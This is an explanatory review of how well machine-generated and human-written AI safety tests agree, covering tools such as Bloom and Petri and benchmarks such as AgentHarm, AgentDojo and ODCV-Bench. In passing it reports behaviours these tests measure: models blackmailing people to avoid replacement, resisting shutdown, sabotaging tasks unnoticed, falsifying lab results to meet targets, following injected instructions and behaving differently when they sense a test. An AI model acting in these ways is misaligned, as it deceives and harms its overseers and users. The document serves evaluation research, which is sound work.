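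Testers could at least repeat the MMLU comparison for behaviours. Suppose a generated flattery set has a tau of 0.8 with a human-written flattery set. If it also has a tau of 0.8 with a human-written sabotage set, the agreement reflects something general about the models, such as how carefully their developers trained them or how well they follow instructions. If the second tau is much lower, the generated scenarios measure something specific to flattery.

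## Evidence from tests of misaligned behaviour

Published comparisons of generated and human-written tests are less direct for misbehaviour than for capabilities. One early dataset contains both generated and human-written questions about the same traits, but the analysis comparing them covers only two models. Newer tools have reproduced rankings from other tests, in one case almost perfectly, but have not produced comparable rates.

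### Questions about a model's own inclinations

Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, had language models write behavioural tests in bulk. The part of their data on risks from advanced AI has about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, such as seeking wealth, seeking power and willingness to coordinate with other AIs. People wrote roughly a third of these questions, and an early version of Claude wrote the rest. One question is whether the model will ever be able to check its own code without human help. The power-seeking answer is "of course", and a model's behaviour rate is the share of questions on which it gives such answers.

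Perez and colleagues reported that crowdworkers agreed with 90% to 100% of the answer labels on generated questions, sometimes more often than they did for human-written ones. But *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* (2024), a reanalysis from a training programme for safety researchers, found that the rates on the two kinds of question differed by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. In the worst case, Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the generated ones. This is a shift of 3.1 in log-odds, larger than the 2.5 shift that raised model A's rate from 2% to 20% in the invented table.

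The gap was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 categories. The significance test only compared repeated runs on the same questions, so it did not account for chance variation in which questions the writers produced. However, with about 500 human-written and 1,000 generated questions per category, this variation would have a standard deviation of less than 3 points.

A newer generator narrowed the gap to 2 or 3 points, but only when the researchers gave it a list of topics taken from the human-written questions, such as the US presidency and how to make the country better. Much of the original disagreement may therefore have come from the questions' topics rather than from a machine having written them. The researchers left the topic list out of their final dataset because they didn't think the human-written questions covered everything worth testing. They had also found missing answer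 choices and wrong answer keys in both sets, and a language model that graded the questions for quality gave the human-written ones a lower average, 7.2 out of 10 against 8.1 for the generated ones. Given these doubts about the human-written set, it isn't clear that matching its rates would improve a generated one.

With only two models, there is just one pair to compare in each category, so these results are almost no help in judging rank agreement. The questions are also hypothetical, and testers have to put models in a situation and observe them to get evidence of what they actually do.

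### Bloom's ranking of four Claude models

Bloom, Anthropic's test-writing tool, does this with simulated conversations. A researcher supplies a *seed* containing a description of the behaviour, the settings and, optionally, example transcripts. A language model then works out how the behaviour might appear, writes scenarios, simulates the user and any software tools, and judges the result. The simulated user adapts to the tested model's replies, and a second run from the same seed may produce new scenarios, so two models tested from one seed don't get identical test items.

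Gupta and colleagues checked one of Bloom's tests against an existing test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 had compared four Claude models on self-preference, the tendency of a model to favour itself when it is supposed to judge neutrally, and found Sonnet 4.5 the least biased. Bloom generated three sets of 50 scenarios for each model and ranked the four models in the same order. The rates can't be compared because the two tests report different quantities.

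This is weak evidence of rank agreement. The panel had only four models, all from one developer, and the generated scenarios weren't independent of the reference. Gupta and colleagues gave Bloom four example transcripts in the system card's format, so the scenarios it generated were in effect new questions for the same test. In that format, the model sees several items, learns that one is its own work, and picks the best.

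Without examples, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote quite different scenarios, including one that asked the tested model to rank three unlabelled research abstracts, one of which described a training method like Claude's. Gupta and colleagues consider this a valid test too, but Claude Sonnet 4 showed much less self-preference in such scenarios. The matching order is therefore evidence that a model can extend a test whose format people have already worked out. Whether it would reach the same order from a description alone is harder to answer and depends on how stable Bloom's rankings are when the settings change.

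### How far the settings moved the order

To measure that stability, Gupta and colleagues reran the self-preference test under different settings and calculated *Kendall's W*, which summarises the agreement among any number of rankings. Suppose there are *m* rankings of *n* models. Add up each model's ranks, and let *S* be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Then

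W = 12*S* / [*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)].

W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every model has the same total. The average Spearman's rho between pairs of rankings is (*m*W − 1)/(*m* − 1).

| Setting varied | Rankings | W | Average rho | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example transcripts (0 to 4) | 5 | 0.66 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| Conversation length (1, 2, 5 or 10 turns) | 4 | 0.63 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
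| Evaluator's reasoning effort (four levels) | 4 | 0.38 | 0.2 | 0.21 |

*Stability of Bloom's ranking of four Claude models, from Gupta and colleagues. The average rho is calculated from W. The p-value is the chance of a W at least this high if the rankings were random.*

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the order was mostly robust to the number of examples and the conversation length, but more sensitive to how much the evaluator model reasoned. This may overstate the robustness, because they report that Sonnet 4.5 came last, meaning least biased, in nearly all configurations, and one such model can produce most of a high W. If one of four models always comes last and the other three fall in random order, W averages 0.68 over five rankings and 0.70 over four. The observed values of 0.66 and 0.63 are no higher. Bloom may have reliably identified the least biased model and ordered the other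 three roughly at random.

Agreement is lower still across levels of reasoning effort, where W is 0.38. If the same one of the four models came last at every level, W would be at least 0.6, so even Sonnet 4.5 must have ranked above last at one or more levels.

The rates also changed with the evaluation's settings. Adding one example transcript raised them for all four models, and further examples of the same kind added little. Rates tended to fall when a conversation went beyond one turn, because the model could then take back a biased first answer. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer also lowered its rate, because it more often noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own entry. None of these settings is the correct one, so Gupta and colleagues advise researchers always to cite a Bloom rate with its seed.

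Sets generated repeatedly with the same settings mostly gave similar rates. The rates varied more for self-preservation, the tendency to resist shutdown or replacement, partly because its judge, GPT-5, often gave a different score when rescoring the same transcript, which Claude judges almost never did.

### The models that write and run the scenarios

Two testers can use the same written scenarios and still get different rates if different models play the user. Gupta and colleagues took scenarios that Claude Opus 4.1 had written for three odd behaviours and had four models play the user, with the same judge throughout. For one behaviour, growing steadily more peppy as a conversation goes on, they tested an ordinary model and a copy instructed to behave this way. The copy scored about 6 points higher than the original on the 10-point scale with three of the models playing the user, but only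 about 1 point higher with GPT-5. A tester who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the instructions hardly worked.

The choice of writer affects the mix of scenarios. When Gupta and colleagues asked models for questions that would reveal political bias, GPT-5 wrote almost only neutral ones. Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than the other models, and Kimi K2 wrote more with a conservative slant. Gupta and colleagues classified the questions but didn't rank any models on them. However, a change of mix alone can reverse the ranking of two models, as with P and Q earlier.

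Evaluation awareness also varied between models. Gupta and colleagues ran 16 models through generated tests of four behaviours, and only Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 repeatedly indicated that they thought they were being tested. If these four behaved better as a result, their ranks improved relative to the other twelve. The only available check suggests that the effect is small. When Gupta and colleagues removed the self-preference runs in which Sonnet 4.5 seemed strongly aware of the test, along with unrealistic and invalid runs, its self-preference rate rose slightly.

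### Models altered on purpose

A tester can check a generated set without a human-written reference by building two models whose ranking is known in advance. Gupta and colleagues did this with ten quirks, including flattery, forming emotional bonds with users and defending inanimate objects. For each quirk, they wrote a system prompt (standing instructions given to a model before a conversation) telling a Claude model to behave that way. They then ran Bloom on both the altered model and the original, hiding the prompt from the models that ran and judged the conversations.

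Bloom clearly separated the altered model from the original in nine cases out of ten. The exception was self-promotion, and the transcripts suggest that this result was correct, since the original model promoted itself about as much as the altered one. Example transcripts made no noticeable difference in these tests, so they show, unlike the self-preference ranking, that Bloom can work from a description alone.

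But these pairs were easy to tell apart. The altered model's instructions contained the description from which Bloom generated the test, so an effect on the score was to be expected. The task is like telling model D from model A, which is easier than telling A from B. The experiment also can't validate a rate, because a prompt that tells a model to show a quirk doesn't fix how often it will. One altered model, whose quirk was labelled "contextual optimism", scored between 7 and 9 in only 24% of scenarios, and nobody knows whether that rate is correct.

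### Why the rates have no reference

Gupta and colleagues didn't compare Bloom's rates with those from existing benchmarks because they thought a direct comparison would be unreliable. Bloom is unlikely to produce the same mix of scenarios as a benchmark, and models are sensitive to context and wording.

Although this is a good reason to expect the rates to differ, the difference is still worth measuring. Suitable references exist for at least two of the four behaviours. Bloom's sabotage test imitates SHADE-Arena, an existing set of environments in which a model tries to complete a harmful side task unnoticed, and uses two SHADE-Arena transcripts as examples. The self-preservation test started from a transcript in an earlier study of models that blackmail people to avoid replacement. Running the 16 models on both the old and new versions of either test, with one judge scoring both, would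 show how well the models' ranking is preserved and how much the rates change. Even a large gap in the rates would be useful to know about, particularly if it were about the same for every model.

### Petri's audits and ordinary chats

Two tests that hardly resemble each other give much stronger rank agreement. One uses Petri, another Anthropic tool, which is meant for exploration. An auditor model receives a short instruction, invents a situation and probes the tested model over many turns, sometimes rewinding the conversation to try another approach. It looks for serious misconduct such as deception, undermining oversight and helping with misuse. The other test uses WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that people had with ChatGPT models between April 2023 and May 2024 and agreed to make public.

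Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, mainly used WildChat to predict how often OpenAI's released models misbehave, but they also used it to rank 15 models from four developers. Each model wrote a new final reply to 10,000 of the conversations. GPT-5.4 Thinking then judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without being given a list of behaviours to look for. Eleven of the models also had Petri scores, which Sheahan and Carroll took from a plot in a January 2026 blog post by the alignment researcher Jan Leike.

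The two rankings had a rho of 0.973 and ordered 53 of the 55 pairs alike, which gives a tau of 0.93. Moving one model two places would make them identical. Even with only 11 models, the 95% interval for rho is roughly 0.90 to 0.99 by the standard approximation. By comparison, the eight reliable persuasion tests described earlier averaged 0.25. The agreement is more surprising because the WildChat prompts are so mundane. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user turns, and in 3% the user had only said hello.

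The data have some weaknesses. Several points in Leike's plot had no labels, so Sheahan and Carroll used release dates to infer which models they represented. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge reversed the order of only five of the 105 pairs among the 15 models, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. Still, mistakes like these would normally lower the agreement between two rankings rather than create it.

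A shared trend is more likely to have inflated the agreement. Sheahan and Carroll found similar trends over time in the two sets of scores, so a ranking of the 11 models by release date might agree quite well with both. Calculating that agreement would give a baseline for the 0.973. A developer choosing between two models released in the same month would need to know how well the tests agree after controlling for release date.

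### A broad safety signal or ordinary failures

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and say they don't know which is right. Models may differ in some general safety tendency that affects both everyday chats and high-stakes situations. WildChat would then measure a milder form of what Petri measures. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may largely reflect everyday failings, such as complying too readily, refusing clumsily, making up facts or following instructions unreliably. Both tests would then be measuring ordinary quality, and their agreement would be poor evidence about deception or resistance to oversight.

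*Pressure Reveals Character* gives the first explanation some support. It scored 24 models on 37 behaviours and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average that captures the most variation between models. The first component accounted for 60.2% of the variance and the second for only 7.8%. Strategic deception was among the behaviours most closely linked to the first component, with a loading of 0.963 (1 is a perfect correlation). Models therefore seem to differ in a broad tendency to misbehave, and generated behavioural tests can only rank models as robustly as capability tests do if such a tendency exists.

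There are two complications. Self-preservation had a loading of −0.113, which means that a model's general score was almost no guide to whether it would resist shutdown. A ranking based on ordinary chats might therefore be a decent proxy for deception and useless for self-preservation, which Petri also targets. The general factor also had a correlation of 0.72 with a capability index across the 19 models that had both scores, so part of what looks like safety may be capability. (With fewer models than behaviours, and one judge model scoring nearly everything, the size of the factor is uncertain as well.)

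The simplest way to separate the two explanations would be to split Petri's score by behaviour. A researcher could rank the 11 models only on deception, undermining oversight and self-preservation, and compare that order with WildChat's. The result would support the broad signal if rho stayed near 0.97, and ordinary failures if rho fell well below the noise ceiling for those behaviours.

Testing altered models could show more directly what affects Petri's overall score. One model might be instructed to undermine oversight whenever it can but otherwise behave normally, and another might be careless with facts but no worse in any other way. If the second model's Petri score worsened more than the first's, it would be hard to read the overall score as a measure of high-stakes conduct.

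### Suites that mix hand-made and generated scenarios

The cleanest comparison would come from a single suite with both human-written and generated scenarios, run on the same models with the same judge. Three suites from 2026 combine human and generated material, but none compares results by source in its main findings.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing generated and human-written scenarios. In its scenarios, an AI agent works on an office task while a simulated user presses it to overstep its authority, for instance by closing a building permit before a fire inspection. Experts designed 112 scenarios, seven for each of 16 risks, and GPT-5.4 used these as examples to write another 960. Over the whole suite, 12 agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of runs on average. The average was 53.6% in a separate analysis of whether safer agents get less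 done, which used only the expert-designed scenarios.

If the same judge produced both figures, the rate on the generated scenarios alone would be about 46%, some 7 points below the rate on the expert-designed ones. But Jia and colleagues don't make clear whether the 47.1% comes from their main judge or from an average of four. One of the four, Llama 4 Maverick, gave a rate of about 54% for the whole suite, so a difference in judges could account for the entire gap.

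Agents seem to rank similarly on the expert-designed scenarios and the whole suite, at least at the extremes. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5.1 were the three safest agents on both, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Doubao-Seed-1.6 and Llama 3.3 70B were the three least safe. These two groups are easy to tell apart, since on the expert-designed scenarios the three safest agents were each unsafe in at most 16% of runs and the three least safe in at least 83%.

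Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mix generated and human-written text within each scenario of *AM-BENCH*, so the scenarios can't be split into a generated set and a human-written set. They generated sample system prompts but wrote two key parts by hand: a threat to the agent, such as a planned shutdown, and an opportunity to respond by doing something harmful. Their results are still useful because they removed each of these parts in turn and ran the same ten models again.

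Without the threat, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of harmful behaviour fell from 62.1% to 34.5%, while GPT-5.4 mini's rose from 14.3% to 18.1%, but only three of the 45 pairs of models changed order, for a tau of 0.87. Without the opportunity, Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell from 54.6% to 14.1% and GPT-5.5's barely changed, from 4.2% to 3.8%, and tau was still 0.84. Without either, no model exceeded 1.3%. A generator that tended to leave out the threat, or to write it too mildly, could therefore get the rates badly wrong and still rank models this varied almost correctly. No single correction would fix its rates, because the models' rates didn't all change in the same way.

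*Pressure Reveals Character* offers the best prospect for a proper comparison. Its 904 scenarios were generated with Bloom, generated with Petri or written by hand, and each scenario's origin is recorded. The scenarios and individual scores are public, so anyone could calculate both rank and rate agreement between the generated and hand-written scenarios for 24 models without running new tests. They would have to do this separately for each behaviour, because the hand-written scenarios may mostly cover different kinds of misconduct from the generated ones.

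## How far established safety tests agree with one another

It is unreasonable to expect a generated set to match a human-written set more closely than two human-written sets match each other. In 2026 several researchers ran established safety tests on the same models, and the rankings often differed. Whether similar disagreement is acceptable in a generated set depends on what causes it.

These tests are an imperfect stand-in for human-written sets, because some are partly generated and others have no clear record of who wrote them. The clearest case of human authorship is *AgentHarm*, a test of whether AI agents carry out openly harmful requests. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) tried having language models write the tasks, found the results unrealistic, and wrote all 110 base tasks by hand, with a second person reviewing each one. HEx-PHI, a set of harmful instructions, came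 from both human and automated work. The comparisons below don't include information on who wrote the items in InjecAgent, AgentDojo, R-Judge or HarmBench, so it is unsafe to assume that people wrote all of them.

### Four agent benchmarks and twelve models

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both measure prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or web page. ODCV-Bench measures how often an agent breaks rules to reach a performance target, for instance by altering patients' lab results to fill a clinical trial. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), who introduced ODCV-Bench in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, call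 its 40 scenarios synthetic but don't say whether a person or a model wrote them.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | none | 92% | 42% | 16% |

*Unsafe scores of five of the twelve models, from Li and colleagues. Higher is less safe.*

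Over the eleven models with complete results, Kendall's W for the four tests was 0.10 (p = 0.94). Four random rankings would have an average W of 0.25, so the tests agreed no better than chance. Ties affect the figure, since ten of the eleven models scored 0% on InjecAgent. Recomputing W from the published rates, with tied models sharing a rank and the standard tie correction, gives 0.19, still below 0.25.

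Llama 4 Maverick is not included in W because it has no AgentHarm score, but its results show how much the choice of test can matter. Attacks succeeded against it in 42% of InjecAgent cases, 21 times the next-highest rate, yet it had the second-lowest misalignment rate of the twelve models on ODCV-Bench. Its ranking on ODCV-Bench also depends on how the scores are summarised. Judges score each run from 0 to 5, and a run counts as misaligned if it scores 3 or more. In Li and colleagues' results for a panel of twelve models, some of them newer, Llama 4 Maverick again had the second-lowest misalignment rate, 16%, but the third-highest average score. It probably received many scores of 1 and 2, which cover abandoned schemes, negligence and unfinished tasks.

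Every attack on three leading models succeeded in AgentDojo and none did in InjecAgent, although both tests measure prompt injection. Li and colleagues explain the 100% rates by saying that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including planted ones. But they calculated the rates as one minus the benchmark's "security" score, and if that score already counted successful attacks, the subtraction would have reversed the ranking. Correcting this among the eleven models with complete results would make the same three models the safest on AgentDojo and Grok 4.20 the least safe on all four tests, and would raise W from 0.10 to about 0.56. There is no direct evidence of such a mistake, and Llama 4 Maverick would still do well on one injection test and badly on the other. Li and colleagues support their figures by showing that four of AgentDojo's five simulated workplaces rank the models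 alike (tau 0.76 to 0.92), but reversing all the rankings would not change how well they agree. The W of 0.10 is therefore weak evidence about how far safety tests agree in general.

### A trade-off that disappeared

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, repeated the exercise with more models. Their main comparison covers 18 models on AgentHarm, InjecAgent and R-Judge, a test in which a model reads records of agents at work and identifies the unsafe ones. Across the 18 models, there was almost no correlation between doing well on AgentHarm and recognising harmless records in R-Judge, with a rho of 0.02. In an early panel of seven models, rho had been −0.64, which suggested a trade-off between refusing harmful tasks and avoiding false alarms about harmless ones.

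When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the sets had a rho of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5, about the share expected from unrelated rankings. The rho for all 18 models is also unstable. It ranges from −0.22 to 0.39 when each developer's models are left out in turn.

Each of the three tests ranks this panel consistently, but the rankings differ between tests. Wang and colleagues report split-half reliabilities between 0.96 and 0.99, so correcting for noise would hardly change the correlations between the tests, which were 0.30 for R-Judge and InjecAgent and −0.33 for InjecAgent and AgentHarm.

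Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, was the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm, with a safety score of 0.89. But it resisted only 32% of InjecAgent's attacks and recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails scores as safe as one that refuses. InjecAgent instead leaves out runs with invalid output, and Llama 3.1 8B produced valid output in only 116 of 300 cases. Counting the rest as successful attacks would lower its resistance to 12%, and counting them as safe would raise it to 74%. Across that range, it would move only from second-worst to seventh-worst of the 22 models with InjecAgent scores.

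### The same responses under different scorers

The agent benchmarks differ in what they measure, how they score it and what their items contain, so it is hard to tell why they disagree. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the effects of scoring and item content. They took five tests of whether models comply with harmful requests, all based on AI companies' usage policies, and used all five tests' scorers on the responses to each test's prompts. They tested 13 open models, including three that had been modified to remove their tendency to refuse. Each model answered each prompt only once, so all five scorers judged the same responses, and any difference between their results on the same prompts came from the scoring.

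Changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points across scorers and 9.9 across prompt sets. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this suggestive, since it held for only eight of the 13 models. The gap between scorers was most extreme on the ForbiddenQuestions prompt set. Its own scorer, which counts almost any answer as unsafe, gave an average unsafe rate of 97%. The JailbreakBench scorer, which requires specific harmful detail, gave 12% on the same responses.

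The rankings differed between tests mostly in the middle. If we exclude the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which barely separates the models, Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two of the models altered to stop refusing were always among the four least safe. A model fine-tuned for finance moved by nine places, and two others fine-tuned for finance and medicine moved by six. A developer is more likely to need help choosing between models like these than between Gemma 2 and a model altered to stop refusing.

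How people chose the prompts also affected how much the results depended on the scorer. Scorers agreed most on prompts from StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, whose creators looked for requests with specific, checkable answers. Scorers agreed least on prompts from HarmEval, whose creators used a toxicity filter to select prompts that *sounded* toxic. If a generator wrote lurid but vague requests, its results would probably depend more on the scorer.

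A model's rank can also depend on how a test scores responses that the judge can't classify. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested small models on HarmBench, a collection of 400 harmful requests, using a rubric that gives half a point to ambiguous responses. For 16 of the models, GPT-4o gave 55% of responses this half point, often because they were irrelevant or incoherent. Shaik and colleagues then compared the models' ranks when these responses were counted as safe, as harmful, as something in between, or left out. On average, a model's best and worst ranks were 7.4 places apart. On Simple Safety Tests, a set of short and plainly dangerous prompts, only 6% of responses were ambiguous, and the average gap was less than one place.

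### Twelve wordings of the judge's instructions

Two testers can use the same judge model and still disagree because they worded its instructions differently. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote twelve versions of the instructions with the same definition of harm and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 apply each to six models' responses to HarmBench. Some versions asked the judge to assess a response claim by claim and others as a whole, and some gave the judge an expert persona. Each combination of these two features had three versions that differed only in phrasing.

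The rankings agreed well, with an average tau of 0.89, so on average fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models changed order between two versions. The rates agreed much less well. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, even though the two versions that produced those extremes ranked the models identically (a tau of 1). Rephrasing alone accounted for a range of up to 20 points.

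| Model | Lower-rate wording | Higher-rate wording |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 8.3% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

*Harmful-response rates on identical responses under two of Zhang's twelve judge instructions.*

Both wordings put the six models in the same order, but four of the rates rose by a factor of 2.8 to 4.5, GPT-4.1's rose by a factor of 1.6, and MiniMax M2's did not change. Because the change in wording affected the models differently, no single correction could convert one set of rates into the other. Other wordings did reverse some pairs. For example, one gave Sonnet a higher rate (16.8%) than GLM-5 (15.0%). When Zhang resampled the requests, these two models changed order between at least two of the wordings in 84% of resamples, whereas DeepSeek V3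 was almost always the least safe.

Most of the variation came from copyright requests, which make up a quarter of HarmBench. Their rate varied by 39.6 points across the twelve wordings, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. The judge seems to apply the shared definition fairly consistently to cybercrime or chemical weapons, but less consistently when deciding whether paraphrasing a copyrighted text is harmful. Zhang collected no human labels, so we can't tell which wording is most accurate.

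Changing the judge model as well lowered the average tau to 0.74. If a tester scored a generated set with one judge and a human-written set with another, a tau of about 0.74 would not count as evidence against the generated scenarios.

### Unreliable tests or different behaviours

These results could mean either that safety tests are too unreliable to serve as a reference for anything, or that they measure different behaviours and so should disagree. For example, a model can refuse to help a fraudster but still follow an instruction hidden in an email.

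The second reading explains most of the disagreement between the agent benchmarks. The three that Wang and colleagues compared agree with themselves almost perfectly, which unreliable tests would not do. Agreement also rises when two tests measure similar things. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for general knowledge, AgentHarm had a rho of 0.72 with a test of whether models comply with harmful requests disguised by standard tricks. The interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, because the analysis covered only 19 models from eight developers, but no other pairing in it had a rho close to 0.72.

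However, two tests with the same label can measure different things. For each category of harm, Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared how the tests ranked the 13 models. For six fairly concrete categories, including fraud, malware and adult content, the average rho was between 0.78 and 0.85. It was 0.29 for privacy, 0.37 for political campaigning, and 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence. One scorer may count an explanation of how data breaches expose people as a privacy harm, while another may count only step-by-step instructions.

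The high figures are less reassuring than they look, because models that had lost the tendency to refuse are easy to tell from the rest. Fraud rankings from different tests had an average rho of 0.84 with one another, but within a single test, the fraud ranking had a rho of 0.81 with the rankings for other harms. Much of the agreement therefore reflects general differences between the models, as it did for the anatomy and nutrition questions in the MMLU comparison.

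The view that safety tests are unreliable is more convincing for rates than for rankings. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave models the same items as multiple-choice and as open questions, and measured safety differed by about 5 points on a test of social bias and 20 on a test of flattery. The two formats also need different scoring, which may account for part of the gap. Gringras also estimated how reliably a combined score from four safety tests would rank six models. The estimate was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from 0 to 0.88, so six models are too few to show whether the combined score is useless or good.

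Rates can vary almost as much within one benchmark. In two ODCV-Bench scenarios, an agent must check whether experimental results meet a statistical threshold and then write a report. Across the same twelve models, the misalignment rate was 66.7% when the report was for a journal and 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal. Li and colleagues therefore say that the benchmark can compare models but can't estimate how often incidents will happen in deployment.

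### Choosing a reference that can settle the question

AgentHarm doesn't measure sabotage, so a generated sabotage set that ranks models differently from it may still be sound. But the set's makers can't defend it by pointing out that AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench also disagree. To check the generated scenarios, a tester needs a reference for the same behaviour, defined closely enough that two people would agree on which responses count. A human-written set or records of real use can provide one.

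The tester should then score both sets with the same judge and identical instructions. Because the responses already exist, it is easy to score them again with different wordings of the instructions. If the gap between the two sets stays about the same under several wordings, the scenarios probably caused it, even if every individual rate moves by 20 points. A gap that appears under only one wording is more likely to come from the judge. The two sets also need the same mix of topics. If the generated set had twice as many copyright requests as the reference, its rates would move more with the judge's wording.

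The last requirement is a measured ceiling on agreement, for both rank order and rates. ODCV-Bench provides a rough example because each of its 40 scenarios has two versions, one that orders the agent to reach a target and one that only makes the target attractive. A calculation from the rates that Li and colleagues published gives a tau-b of 0.75 between the two versions across twelve models, and a model's two rates differ by 7 percentage points on average. Since the versions share the same files, tools and judges, agreement this close between a generated set and either version would be a good result. Part of the difference between versions is sampling noise, because each rate is based on at most 40 runs.

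A better ceiling would come from comparing scenarios that two teams wrote for the same behaviour without seeing each other's work. Splitting one team's set in half is easier but gives too high a ceiling, because both halves share that team's habits. Wang and colleagues' reliabilities of 0.96 and above are split-half ceilings. A generated set with a rho of 0.8 would fall well below them, yet it might agree with the human-written set as closely as a second human team's set would.

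## Rates in real use as the reference

Even perfect agreement with a human-written set wouldn't show how often a model will misbehave after release. The *deployment rate* is the behaviour rate among the conversations or tasks that a released model actually handles, so it averages over everything people use the model for:

deployment rate = sum over all situations of (share of use × behaviour rate in that situation).

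A test's rate is the same kind of average, but the shares depend on whoever chose the scenarios. People who write safety tests look for situations where they expect trouble, because they would find almost nothing with a set of recipe requests and spelling corrections. The test would therefore give a much higher rate than real use does, even if the model behaved in every test scenario exactly as it would with a real user.

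Estimating a deployment rate requires records of what users do, which developers rarely share. Most of the evidence below therefore comes from OpenAI, whose researchers compared several kinds of test with conversations between users and its released models.

### Difficult prompts and ordinary conversations

Before a release, OpenAI runs the new model on prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues call these Challenging Prompts. On those about graphic violence, GPT-5.4 gave an unsafe reply 16.9% of the time. After release, it did so in 13.7 of every 100,000 replies, a rate about 1,200 times lower. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on such prompts do not represent average traffic.

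Dividing every score by 1,200 would not give the deployment rates, because the ratio is about 330 for harassment and 60 for sexual content. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the difficult prompts about extremism and non-violent crime, although it gave some to real users. The scores also don't show which problems are more common in real use. GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often on the violence prompts as on those about sexual content, but in real use disallowed sexual content was eight times as common as graphic violence.

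Real users wrote these prompts, so artificial wording can't explain the gap. Selection can, since OpenAI deliberately kept the cases that had gone wrong.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues avoid this selection with a method they call *deployment simulation*, which takes its situations from real use in the proportions in which they occur. It has five steps:

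1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit over the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix the grader's instructions for each behaviour. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
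5. After release, run the same grader on the new model's replies to real users and compare.

The researchers forecast the rates of 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4 by replaying conversations with GPT-5.2, then checked the forecasts against about 700,000 real conversations. The behaviours include disallowed content, such as harassment, and misaligned conduct, such as inventing search results. The researchers also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models in the series.

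The simulation covers one reply at a time, in a conversation that the older model helped to shape, so it can't show how users would adapt to the new model. (Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early trials.) The reference also covers only part of real use, because Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who do not allow OpenAI to train on their data. One grader, GPT-5 Thinking, scored both the simulated and the real replies, so its mistakes affect both rates. A good match therefore shows that the forecast predicted what the grader would flag, correctly or not.

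### More common or less common

Williams and colleagues score the direction of a change separately from the rate, since a forecast can get one right and the other wrong. Predicting the direction correctly amounts to rank agreement on a panel of two models, the old and the new.

Nine kinds of disallowed content, followed over three releases, give 27 changes in the real rate. In 13 of them, the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation got the direction right in 12 of those 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties on extremism, where every model scored 0%, so the prompts could not show a change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10, a much smaller gap. Among the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times,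 little better than chance.

Simulations can show the correct direction of change even when their rates are too low, because the researchers compare one simulation with another. GPT-5's harassment rate was 27.5 per 100,000 replies in simulation and 32.0 in real use. GPT-5.1's was 38.6 in simulation and 70.4 in real use. Both simulated rates were too low, but they still showed an increase from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1.

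### How close the rates came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and actual rates across 60 combinations of behaviour and model. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

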